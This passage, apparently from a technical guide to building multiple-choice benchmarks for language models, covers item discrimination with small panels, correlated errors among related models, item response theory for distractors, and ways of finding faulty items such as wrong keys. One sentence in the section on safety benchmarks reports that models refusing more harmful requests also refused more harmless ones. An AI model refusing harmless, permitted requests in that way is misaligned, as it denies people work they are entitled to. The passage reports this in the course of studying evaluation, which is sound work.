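In a pilot with 40 models, an item with an observed correlation of 0.30 could be excellent or useless. A fixed threshold will also reject many good items. If 1,000 items all had a true correlation of 0.30, about 260 would fall below 0.20 in such a pilot, and about 30 would have negative observed correlations.

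The results for the worked items are just as uncertain. Their upper-lower indices of 0.40 and 0.20 each have a standard error of about 0.15, so the pilot does not establish that Item 1 discriminates better. In Item 2, eight strong models and six weak ones chose A, but the counts would be equal if one of those strong models had chosen the key and one more weak model had chosen A. A more reliable warning is that all eight strong models that missed the item chose A.

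Even D's failure in Item 1 is uncertain. If 5% of similar models would choose D, a panel of 40 would still have about a 13% chance of including none of them.

A builder can estimate how many false alarms to expect by simulating a panel of the same size answering items with no faults. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) did this with 29 models and 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and found its statistics informative only when compared with simulated data.

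### Why related models make this worse

The intervals above are too narrow if a panel includes related models, because related models tend to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to MMLU. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same distractor about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for 15 models.

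Independent test-takers also agree often when one distractor is much more tempting than the rest, so high agreement alone does not show that models are related. In Item 2, the wrong answers split 14, 4 and 2. Two independent test-takers choosing in those proportions would agree 54% of the time, close to 60%.

Comparing pairs of models gives better evidence. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same basic design in a larger set of 349. Some pairs were near-duplicates. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the companies had disclosed no connection. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. This is a problem for test builders, who rely on strong models to show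 whether a distractor is fair.

A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of the cost. If the responses of any two models on an item have an average correlation of *ρ* beyond what their general ability explains, then

effective number of models = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 40 models are equivalent to about 8 independent ones, and 400 models to only about 10. The formula is meant for shares, such as an item's difficulty, and is only a rough guide for correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to nine models that judged texts rather than took a test, and found that they were equivalent to about two independent judges.

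One remedy is to count closely related models as one. Suppose five of the eight strong models that chose A in Item 2 are versions of the same model. Counting them as one leaves 16 strong models, four of which chose A, so the share drops from 40% to 25%, below Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek's limit of a third.

Removing related models from the panel does not eliminate shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated strongly across questions, and the correlation was not clearly stronger between models from the same family.

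The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which analysed 122 models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. Removing all the models from any one of the five largest developers hardly changed the estimates of how well each item discriminated (correlations were about 0.99), so the results did not depend on any single company's models. But this check cannot detect mistakes that all companies' models share, and estimates from a panel of 40 models would be less stable.

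### Why discrimination depends on the panel

An item's discrimination depends partly on the panel, because almost any reasonable item will appear to discriminate well if the models range widely in ability. The ordinary multiple-choice items in *EduArt* had an average point-biserial of 0.61 on its models, compared with 0.25 for the classroom items described above. The art-history questions may be better, but models can also differ far more in ability than students in one university course. Halving the spread of ability would reduce a correlation of 0.60 to about 0.35, according to the standard formula for a restricted range.

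An item that separates small models from large ones may be useless for comparing the best two. The questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for example, separated middling models well but were much less precise for the strongest. A builder who wants to rank leading models should recalculate discrimination using only the stronger half of the panel, although this leaves even fewer models to work with.

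Translation can change discrimination too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.10 between discrimination estimates for the same mathematics problems in different languages. The paper attributes this to the wording in each language, but noisy estimates would also correlate weakly, so wording may not be the whole explanation. Either way, translated items need to be piloted separately.

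### Keeping, editing or dropping an item

With panels this small, the statistics are best used to decide which items experts should read first. The thresholds in the table come mostly from tests of people, and a test builder with a very mixed panel may want a higher point-biserial threshold.

| Result of the pilot | What to check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Point-biserial of at least 0.20, and every distractor attracts mainly weaker models | Whether the result survives removing close relatives | Keep |
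| Every model is right | Whether weaker models also get it right | Drop from a ranking test, but keep if the test must cover the topic |
| No model is right | Key and wording | Keep if experts confirm the key; otherwise correct or drop |
| Hardly any model chooses one distractor (Item 1) | Whether the item is simply easy | Keep the item, and replace or delete the distractor |
| A third or more of strong models choose one distractor (Item 2) | Experts answer without seeing the key | Wrong key: correct it and rescore. Two correct answers: edit. Misconception: keep for diagnosis, and consider replacing the distractor in a ranking test |
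| Point-biserial near zero or negative, with no suspicious distractor | Ambiguous wording, answer extraction, and whether the item tests a different skill | Edit and pilot again, or drop if nobody can explain the result |
| Models change their answers when the order changes | Whether they are guessing | Keep if the item is sound, and average over several orders |
| Experts cannot agree on the answer | Whether clearer wording would settle it | Edit, or drop if they still disagree |

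Items that no model solves need particular care because they may be either faulty or just hard. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 items from benchmarks that combine text and images, and found 695 that none answered correctly. A manual check showed that 27.8% of those were faulty. Dropping all 695 would have removed about 500 items that may have been sound but hard, while keeping them all would have left nearly 200 faulty ones in the test.

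An edited item needs another pilot, because a new distractor can draw answers away from the key and the other distractors. Reading every suspicious item takes time, and the section "Finding faulty items and deciding when to drop the options" covers ways to automate part of the search.

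## Modelling each wrong answer with item response theory

The counts and correlations from a pilot describe how one panel answered, whereas item response theory (IRT) predicts the chance of each response at every level of ability. Some IRT models give each distractor its own curve, which lets an analyst calculate how much a wrong choice reveals about the ability of the person or language model that made it.

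### Formulas for right and wrong answers

The usual starting point is the two-parameter model, which Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, writes as

*P*(correct) = exp(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) ÷ (1 + exp(*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's location, *b*, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. IRT writers call *b* the difficulty, and it rises as items get harder, while the share of correct answers falls. The slope, *a*, determines how sharply the chance of success rises around *b*. Fixing *a* at 1 for every item gives the Rasch model.

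For an item with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1, a test-taker of average ability has a 23% chance of success and one at ability 2 has a 77% chance. The three-parameter model adds a floor, *g*, to allow for lucky guesses:

*P*(correct) = *g* + (1 − *g*) × (the two-parameter value)

With *g* = 0.25, the average test-taker's chance rises from 23% to 42%. The calculation is the same as the guessing formula in "Deciding what the wrong answers are for", with a probability in place of the share of answers known. A four-parameter version also lowers the maximum chance below 1, for items that even the strongest test-takers sometimes miss.

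All these formulas combine the distractors into a single wrong response. If the slope is positive, the predicted chance of success always rises with ability, so the formulas can't reproduce the dips that Sadler found in the astronomy test.

### A curve for every option

Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, gave each option two numbers of its own. In the nominal response model, the chance of choosing option *k* is

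*P*<sub>k</sub>(*θ*) = exp(*a*<sub>k</sub>*θ* + *c*<sub>k</sub>) ÷ (the sum of exp(*a*<sub>h</sub>*θ* + *c*<sub>h</sub>) over all the options *h*)

The intercept *c*<sub>k</sub> is the option's basic appeal, and the slope *a*<sub>k</sub> determines how that appeal changes with ability. Only differences between options matter, so analysts usually make the slopes sum to zero and do the same for the intercepts. With two options, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

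The example below uses a shortened version of Sadler's question about why summer is hotter than winter, with invented values. The key is the Sun's height in the sky, the misconception is the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the weak distractor is ocean currents.

| Option | Slope *a* | Intercept *c* | exp(*aθ* + *c*) at ability 0 | Chance at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
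| Misconception | 0 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.51 |
| Weak distractor | −1 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The three values in the fourth column add up to 3.26, and dividing each by that total gives the chances. Repeating the calculation at other ability levels gives the curves.

| Ability | Key | Misconception | Weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
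| 1 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The misconception's curve rises and then falls, even though its slope is zero. As ability rises, an option becomes more popular wherever its slope is above the average slope of all the options, weighted by how often test-takers at that ability choose each one. At ability −1 that average is −0.35, so the misconception is becoming more popular. At ability 1 the average is 0.54, so the misconception is becoming less popular as more test-takers choose the key. Its popularity peaks at an ability of about −0.25, and it is the most popular option between −1 and 0.5.

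### What the choice of distractor adds

Fisher information measures how precisely ability can be estimated from a response. If responses to different items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. In the nominal model, an item's information is the variance of its options' slopes, weighted by how often test-takers at that ability choose each option. An item whose options all have the same slope therefore provides no information about ability.

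At ability 0, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The average slope is 0.307 × 1 + 0.507 × 0 + 0.186 × (−1) = 0.121.
2. The average squared slope is 0.307 + 0.186 = 0.493.
3. The information in the full choice is 0.493 − 0.121² ≈ 0.48.
4. For right-or-wrong scoring, the two distractors count as one response. Their average slope is −0.186 ÷ 0.693 = −0.269, which is 1.269 below the key's.
5. The information in a right-or-wrong score is 0.307 × 0.693 × 1.269² ≈ 0.34.

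Recording which distractor was chosen therefore adds 0.14, or about 40%. A 50-item test scored by option would be about as precise at this ability as a 70-item test scored right or wrong.

Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, give a general rule for how much information is lost when several responses are merged into one. Here the loss is the share of wrong answers multiplied by the variance of their slopes, 0.693 × 0.197 ≈ 0.14. The loss is never negative, but it can be very small.

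| Ability | Information, right or wrong | Information, full choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 304% |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 111% |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 5% |

Nearly all the benefit of scoring every option is at the lower end of the ability scale. Strong test-takers make few errors, and most of those go to the same distractor. Bock found a similar pattern in a large sample of answers to 20 vocabulary items. Scoring every option was substantially more precise than right-or-wrong scoring for people below the median ability, and about equally precise for people above it. That is discouraging for a leaderboard of the best language models, although items located higher on the scale would move the benefit up.

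The choice between two distractors can also be diagnostic without adding information about ability. Suppose one distractor reflects the belief that heavier objects push harder, and another the belief that more active objects do. These are different misconceptions, but the distractors might have the same slope. If so, knowing which one a student chose would add nothing to the estimate of ability, although a teacher would want to know it. To look for misconceptions, *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* (2025) extends the nominal model beyond a single ability scale.

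### Test-takers who guess

At ability −4, the formula predicts that 95% of test-takers will choose ocean currents. In the nominal model, the predicted share choosing the option with the lowest slope always approaches 100% as ability falls. People who know nothing about the seasons would surely spread their answers more widely across the options.

A family of "don't know" models, which Lee and Jo trace to Samejima in 1979 and Thissen and Steinberg in 1984, deals with this by adding a hidden group of guessers. In Thissen and Steinberg's version, the chance of choosing option *k* becomes

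*P*<sub>k</sub>(*θ*) = (exp(*a*<sub>k</sub>*θ* + *c*<sub>k</sub>) + *d*<sub>k</sub> × exp(*a*<sub>0</sub>*θ* + *c*<sub>0</sub>)) ÷ (exp(*a*<sub>0</sub>*θ* + *c*<sub>0</sub>) + the sum of exp(*a*<sub>h</sub>*θ* + *c*<sub>h</sub>) over all the options *h*)

The slope *a*<sub>0</sub> and intercept *c*<sub>0</sub> belong to the hidden state of not knowing, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the share of guessers who pick option *k*. The shares add up to 1 but can differ, since guessers may prefer the first or longest option.

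Adding guessers to the seasons item, with *a*<sub>0</sub> = −2, *c*<sub>0</sub> = −1 and equal shares, changes little at ability 0, where the key still gets 31%, but at ability −4 each option now gets about a third. As ability rises from −4, the chance of a correct answer falls to 20% at ability −1 and then rises again. This is the dip from Sadler's data. The weakest students get some items right by luck, while slightly better ones choose wrong answers because they have learned something false. Lee and Jo prove that, in models of this kind, such a dip requires at least two routes to the correct answer, which here are guessing and knowing.

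Guessing also makes the calculation of information less reliable. In the seasons item, the full choice provides information of 0.26 at ability −2 without guessers but only 0.02 with them. The plain formula counts a choice of ocean currents as strong evidence of low ability, when it would often be a random pick.

In *Multiple-Choice Tests*, García-Pérez (2014) found that the nominal model and Thissen and Steinberg's version both appeared to extract more information from a real test than the three-parameter model did. Simulations then showed that this advantage was largely an artefact, and García-Pérez concluded that the nominal model has the wrong structure for multiple-choice items. Thissen and Steinberg's version did better than the three-parameter model only when a distractor's popularity rose and then fell (or the reverse) as ability increased, which García-Pérez says is rare in real data.

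In Sadler's data, all 47 items had a distractor that became more popular as ability rose before becoming less popular. Sadler built the test from known misconceptions, but in most tests many distractors only lose popularity as ability rises. The case for modelling individual distractors is therefore strongest when the wrong answers reflect beliefs that test-takers acquire and later abandon.

### Fitting option curves to 189 language models

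In *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026), Fei, Zhang and colleagues apply the nominal response model to language models, and believe they were the first to do so. They tested 189 models, released between February 2019 and May 2026, on 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and ARC's Challenge Set. The items had two to ten options, averaging 5.8.

Fei and colleagues recorded the probability that each language model gave to every option letter, rather than only the option it chose. If a model gives B a 50% chance and D a 45% chance, this method shows how close it came to choosing D. It yields far more data per item than a school exam, where each student selects only one option.

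They added three terms to the nominal model for habits that have little to do with ability:

- **Sharpness** (*s*) allows for overall confidence. Two language models can rank the options identically while one gives its favourite 90% and the other 50%.
- **Position** (*δ*<sub>k</sub>) allows for a liking for, say, the first option whatever it contains.
- **Guessing** (*ρ*<sub>k</sub>) describes how a language model spreads its choices over the positions when an item is too hard for it.

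The first two terms change each option's score to *u*<sub>k</sub> = *s* × (*a*<sub>k</sub>*θ* + *c*<sub>k</sub> + *δ*<sub>k</sub>). A weight *G*, between 0 and 1, then controls how far guessing takes over, so that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

exp((1 − *G*) × *u*<sub>k</sub> + *G* × *ρ*<sub>k</sub>)

*G* increases as the item's location rises above the language model's ability. Fei and colleagues approximate that location from the options' slopes and intercepts. The formula reduces to Bock's when *G* is 0, *s* is 1 and the position terms are 0.

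To test the formula, they hid a fifth of the responses at a time and predicted them from the rest. It predicted the language model's preferred option 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Bock's model fitted to single choices and 64.3% for the best right-or-wrong formula. Its lead was smaller when predicting whether an answer was correct, at 84.0% against 82.3%. Removing any one of the three terms lowered accuracy on option prediction by no more than 0.3 points, but Bock's model fitted to the same probabilities, without any of the terms, reached only 65.7%. The terms apparently overlap, so that two of them can largely make up for the loss of the third.

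The paper's main claims concern the value of wrong answers:

- Knowing which distractor a language model preferred added an average of 101% to the information in a right-or-wrong score, and the gain was positive on every benchmark.
- Ability estimates from wrong answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.943 with estimates from the full data.
- The 41 most informative items reproduced the ranking from all 31,554 with a Kendall correlation of 0.85. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

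### How much the distractors really contributed

The 101% gain would be equivalent to doubling the length of every test, but it comes from the nominal part of the formula. Fei and colleagues include guessing when they estimate the slopes, which should make those estimates less distorted than in a plain nominal model. But their information calculation still describes a test-taker that responds according to ability, so it may overstate how much a guess reveals, the problem García-Pérez identified. The figure is also an average over the whole range of ability, which would hide differences like the one in the seasons item, where the gain is 5% for strong test-takers and 304% for weak ones.

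The result for wrong answers alone shows that errors are not random, but it doesn't show that using them improves the ranking. Right-or-wrong data alone had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the full estimates, higher than the 0.943 from errors. With over 30,000 items, the distractors could add very little to that. The full estimates also used the same wrong answers, which raises both correlations. And the language models were easy to rank because they ranged from one with 70 million parameters to the recent DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

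Which items a language model misses can also indicate its ability. A model whose errors are all on hard items is probably strong, whichever distractors it chose. A cleaner test would be to give several language models of similar accuracy a short set of items and check whether their wrong answers predicted their ranking on a separate test.

The 41-item test cuts the number of items by a factor of 770, but a Kendall correlation of 0.85 means that about one pair of models in 13 changes order. If most of those pairs are close in rank, as seems likely, the short test is good for placing a new language model roughly but not for deciding which of two leading models is ahead.

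Fei and colleagues also compared their ability estimates with the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They could match 48 language models between the two.

| Measure | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| Nominal model, fitted to probabilities | 0.766 |
| Nominal model, fitted to single choices | 0.831 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.866 |
| Four-parameter model, right or wrong | 0.885 |
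| Nominal model with all three added terms | 0.920 |

Adding distractor data alone made the ranking worse than counting correct answers. The improvement came only with the corrections for sharpness, position and guessing. Those corrections may have made the information in the distractors usable, or they may have helped mainly by removing bias that would also distort right-or-wrong scores. Separating the two explanations would require a right-or-wrong formula with similar corrections, and the comparison includes none. The lead over the four-parameter model is modest relative to the standard errors of the two correlations, 0.015 and 0.021, though some of that error probably cancels out because both correlations come from the same 48 language models. Arena votes are also an imperfect standard, because people may reward style as much as knowledge.

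All the probabilities come from the first letter after the prompt, with reasoning switched off, so the estimated curves may not describe how current systems make mistakes in normal use. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, make a similar point about correct answers, that the probability of a letter under one prompt need not equal the chance that a reasoning system reaches the right answer. Many companies also don't provide option probabilities. Some of the services that Fei and colleagues used returned only the 20 most likely next pieces of text, and the researchers assigned a probability of zero to any option not on that list.

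Fei and colleagues also report that newer benchmarks have more informative distractors per item. They call a distractor informative if it is the most likely response at some level of ability, as both distractors in the seasons item are. But newer benchmarks also tend to have more options, and an item with nine distractors has more chances to include an informative one than an item with three. The higher count therefore doesn't show that builders have become better at writing wrong answers. It would be fairer to compare the share of distractors that are informative.

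### Whether one ability is enough

The formulas above give each test-taker a single ability, so a more able language model must have a better chance of answering correctly on every item with a positive slope. Fei and colleagues apply this assumption to 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, and acknowledge it as a limitation.

One can reasonably argue for assuming a single ability. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) points out that language models all learn by predicting text from the internet, and suggests that this shared training may be the main influence on their performance, even on very different tests. Evidence from individual benchmarks is mostly compatible with this assumption. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that item response models with two to five abilities did not consistently fit individual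 benchmarks better than models with one.

Combining benchmarks is riskier because it can hide a decline on one of them. The same paper describes a language model called Amber, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, declined during training. A formula with a single ability score for all the benchmarks estimated that Amber was improving, because it gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

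In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer failure across eight safety benchmarks, where a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in language models' estimated abilities and three explained 77%. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, so models that did well on one test tended to do badly on another.

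Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, relax a different assumption, that abilities follow a bell curve. This makes their method, PSN-IRT, suitable for panels with a cluster of strong systems and a few weak ones. It uses one neural network to estimate each language model's ability and another to estimate four properties of each item, then combines these estimates in the four-parameter formula. It still gives each language model only one ability and records answers only as right or wrong.

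Zhou and colleagues fitted PSN-IRT to 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, some of them not multiple-choice, and then chose the 1,000 most informative items. Among the strong language models, the ranking on those items had a Kendall correlation of 0.905 with human preferences, compared with 0.238 for the full set. These values fit a comparison of only seven models, with one of the 21 pairs in the wrong order on the chosen items and eight on the full set. The improvement is encouraging, but the sample is small. It is also hard to see how 12 right-or-wrong answers can determine four properties of an item. The researchers checked that their estimates were stable when they removed items, but a better check would be to change the language models.

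A latent-space model drops the assumption that stronger systems have the advantage on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, place language models and items on a map and start from the Rasch model:

log-odds of a correct answer = *θ* + *β* − (distance between the language model and the item)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and *β* is the item's easiness. Two language models with the same *θ* can do well on different items, depending on which items are close to each model on the map.

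Luo and colleagues fitted it to 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models had almost the same score, with 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding the map improved predictions of hidden responses even after the researchers had allowed for the task and the correct answer.

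Much of the map reflected answering habits. On a task about who is telling the truth, one language model correctly answered all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and missed all 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the reverse. They scored 49% and 51%, so a single ability scale would place them close together, although neither seems to have been solving the problems.

The researchers then estimated how much each language model gained or lost from such habits. When they removed this effect from the scores, the two systems with almost equal totals ended up 717 places apart. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one. After a similar adjustment for option labels in a smaller experiment with 17 language models, the ranking's correlation with one based on the full text of the options fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Before interpreting a second dimension as a second ability, an analyst should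 check whether it simply separates items by their correct answer.

### Choosing a formula for a small panel

The two-parameter model estimates two numbers per item, while the nominal model estimates four for a three-option item and 18 for a ten-option item. If half of a panel of 40 language models answer a ten-option item correctly, only 20 wrong choices are spread across the nine distractors, so many of the curves will be very poorly estimated.

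Large samples don't remove the problem for unpopular options. *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (Smith, Kazmi and colleagues, 2024) used the nominal model to rank the wrong answers in widely used tests. Each dataset had more than 9,000 sets of responses, but the rankings still differed noticeably between datasets, possibly because few people chose some of the options.

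Even simple formulas can give unreliable estimates when the panel is small. If all the stronger systems happen to answer an item correctly and all the weaker ones get it wrong, the best-fitting slope is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by splitting their language models in two and choosing the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding a prior, which penalises extreme values, raised the figure to 68%. They found that the two-parameter model was usually enough, but most of their tests used free-response questions, where lucky guesses matter less. On multiple-choice items, Fei and colleagues predicted correctness slightly better with a guessing floor than without one.

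The probabilities a language model gives each option provide more data than a record of whether it answered correctly. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that adding models with known probabilities improved item estimates more than adding models with only right-or-wrong records. They assumed that the probabilities measure the same thing as final answers, with less noise. For reasoning systems, a test builder can estimate these probabilities from repeated runs.

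For a panel of about 40 language models, a sensible default is a two-parameter or three-parameter model with priors, along with a simple plot of how often weak, middling and strong language models choose each option. The nominal model becomes worthwhile when comparable probabilities are available or when many systems have chosen the distractors. It could then also help compare sources of distractors. A builder could give the same panel the same stems with wrong answers from naive respondents, experts and language models, and measure how much information each set adds.

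## Finding faulty items and deciding when to drop the options

At five minutes per item, an expert would need about six months of full-time work to read all of MMLU-Pro, so most builders need an automatic way to decide which items to read first. Wrong keys deserve priority because they lower the scores of models that answer correctly. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. Truong and colleagues report that when other researchers corrected the set, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest in the ranking.

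### Wrong keys

When an item's answer key is wrong, strong models tend to agree on some other option, while weak models spread their guesses. Truong and colleagues searched for such items by checking how each one correlates with the others in the test. If a single ability determines how likely a model is to answer each item correctly, models that get one item right should also do better on the others, so no two items should have a negative correlation. For each of nine benchmarks, they averaged each item's correlations with all the others and gave reviewers the 50 items with the lowest averages. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty.

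Many of those faults were ambiguous questions or scoring errors rather than wrong keys. In one scoring error, a program rejected "$7.00" because the answer sheet had "7". In a separate check of 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were faulty, and over 90% of those faults were scoring errors. Other items had no correct option. A Thai exam question asked for the number of nouns in a passage, and the answer was seven, but scanning software had apparently misread the Thai numeral 7 as a 3. Some MMLU items came from exams with five options, and the compilers had dropped the correct one to get down to four.

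Land and Bikel, in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, check whether stronger models are more or less likely to choose the key. They fit the four-parameter formula to each item twice, once with the curve's ceiling at 1, so that a strong enough model always chooses the key, and once with it at 0, so that a strong enough model never does. An item is suspicious if the second version fits better. They tested 114 models on 20,986 items. Leaving aside items whose best answer was a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key.

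A much simpler rule, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them, came close to the full method. Of the top 200 items, 91.5% had a wrong key. A test builder who wants to avoid the statistics could start with this rule. The full method also works with fewer models. Its precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

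The 95% figure relies on GPT-5.4, which decided which keys were wrong after reading other models' arguments. If strong models share a mistake, both the statistics and GPT-5.4 could mark a correct key as wrong. The figure is also weak evidence about how the method would do on a science exam, because 842 of the 874 flagged items came from tests in which a model picks the best of several chatbot replies, and only 32 came from factual multiple-choice tests. The method also can't rank an item on which every model gives the same answer, so the builder has to check separately any item that all the models miss.

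Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced all the distractors with city names, which should make the key obvious, and then looked for items that models still got wrong. They recorded the probabilities that three small models gave to each option letter. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 60% to 99%, and only 30 items across four benchmarks remained to be read. In 21 of those, the city names had caused the failure. For example, any city is a correct answer to a question that asks which option is *not* a mammal. The other nine had possible faults, including three wrong keys and a set of fractions that a program had converted into dates.

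This method is bad at finding wrong keys. If the stem is "3 + 4", the key is 8, and the other options are Lima, Oslo and Cairo, any competent model will choose 8 because it is the only number.

| Method | Models | Flagged items checked | Faulty | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with other items | 40 to 91 | 50 per benchmark | up to 84% | Mostly subject experts |
| Two fitted ceilings | 114 | 200 | 95% | GPT-5.4 |
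| City names | 3 | 2 | 100% | Experts |
| City names, plus GPT-4o-mini as a reviewer | 3 | 11 | 36% | Experts |

The perfect precision in the third row is based on only two flagged items, both faulty. Experts had found nine faulty items in that sample of 373, so the method missed seven. Adding GPT-4o-mini raised the number found to four but also produced seven false alarms. A method can easily reach high precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, so a builder who wants a clean test also needs to know how many faults remain.

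### Sound items that look wrong

These filters could also remove good items built on misconceptions. If the panel had no very strong models, an item like Sadler's day-and-night question, which middling students missed more often than very weak ones, would correlate negatively with the rest of the test, and both statistical methods would probably flag it. Land and Bikel acknowledge that response data can't distinguish a wrong key from a plausible distractor that strong models choose.

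Their own results suggest that real errors don't cause false alarms if the panel includes models that no longer make them. About 6,150 of the items were mathematics problems whose distractors came from wrong answers that more than 50 open models had given. The method flagged only 26 of these (0.4%). But most of the errors were probably calculation slips, which strong models avoid more easily than false beliefs.

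On GPQA Diamond, where the distractors are much harder to rule out, the rate was nearly 4%. Land and Bikel assumed that every GPQA key was right, so they counted the six flagged items mentioned earlier as false alarms. Some may be genuine faults. In one item, a chemist might reasonably defend either of two answers. It asks what chemists should do before simulating how a new molecule with many possible forms binds to its target. The key is to combine computer predictions with early laboratory tests, while the strong models' most common answer is to study all the forms and prioritise those most likely to be active.

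Testing later, stronger models may help to separate the two cases. These models should start to choose the key if the item contains a misconception that fades with ability, but reject it even more consistently if the key is wrong. A builder who stores the responses can rerun the statistics with each new generation of models.

Until then, nobody should delete flagged items automatically. Even at 84% precision, deleting 50 flagged items would remove eight sound ones, which would tend to be those on which the best models share a mistake. Losing them would raise the top scores and remove some of the test's best evidence about what those models get wrong.

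### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also look for faults by reading the items, without a panel's responses. Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker, which uses this method to look for clues in the options, writing faults and items that are already online. They compared its judgments with 8,042 human judgments. About half of the human judgments came from an earlier study of university-level exams. The researchers made the rest, and a second person who checked a sample agreed with them over 80% of the time.

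The table gives the results for the best judge in each case. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement.

| Check | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement if nothing is flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item is online | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Clues in the options | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing faults, AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
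| Writing faults, student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

On student exams, faults were so rare that a program that approved every item would have agreed with people more often than Gemini did. The published figures imply that only about 30% of Gemini's warnings there were right. BenchMarker uses whichever model did best on each writing rule, so the complete tool may be more accurate, but its warnings are still better for choosing which items to review than for deciding which are faulty.

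### Several correct options

BenchMarker's judges predicted that about 8% of items from student exams and 30% of other items had more than one correct answer. The rate was 45% in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge written by crowd workers. One example asks where you could get something made of wool that cannot be worn, and the options include both a fabric store and a clothing factory.

The problem is common when a question calls for judgement. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber discuss an item in which Ash retakes a failed test and does well, and the test-taker has to say whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The key is "accomplished", but people considered "proud" the most plausible. The item comes from a study in which people preferred a distractor to the key in more than a fifth of the common-sense questions.

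These items are harder to catch with response statistics than wrong keys, because strong models may split between two options instead of agreeing on one that isn't the key. Land and Bikel found most of them further down their list, where precision was lower. The usual repair is to replace one of the options or add a criterion to the stem. If neither works, the question probably has no single best answer and doesn't belong in a test scored as right or wrong.

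### Clues in the options

In a choices-only test, a tester removes the stem and asks a model to pick the answer from the options. If four options contain no clues to the answer, the model should be right about 25% of the time. When Song and Park masked every word of the stem, their three small models averaged 58% on HellaSwag, 40% on ARC, 33% on MMLU and 27% on CommonsenseQA.

Many researchers read such scores as proof that the options give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, show that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks from the options alone. They attribute this to the multiple-choice format itself. A model only needs to tell the key from the distractors, whether or not it could have answered the question without options.

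Balepur and colleagues think this interpretation overlooks how the models succeed. One of their items has the options used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model could take a shortcut and choose the can because soda is the only drink. Or it could notice that the other three are hard to recycle, work out that the question is about recycling, and answer it from knowledge.

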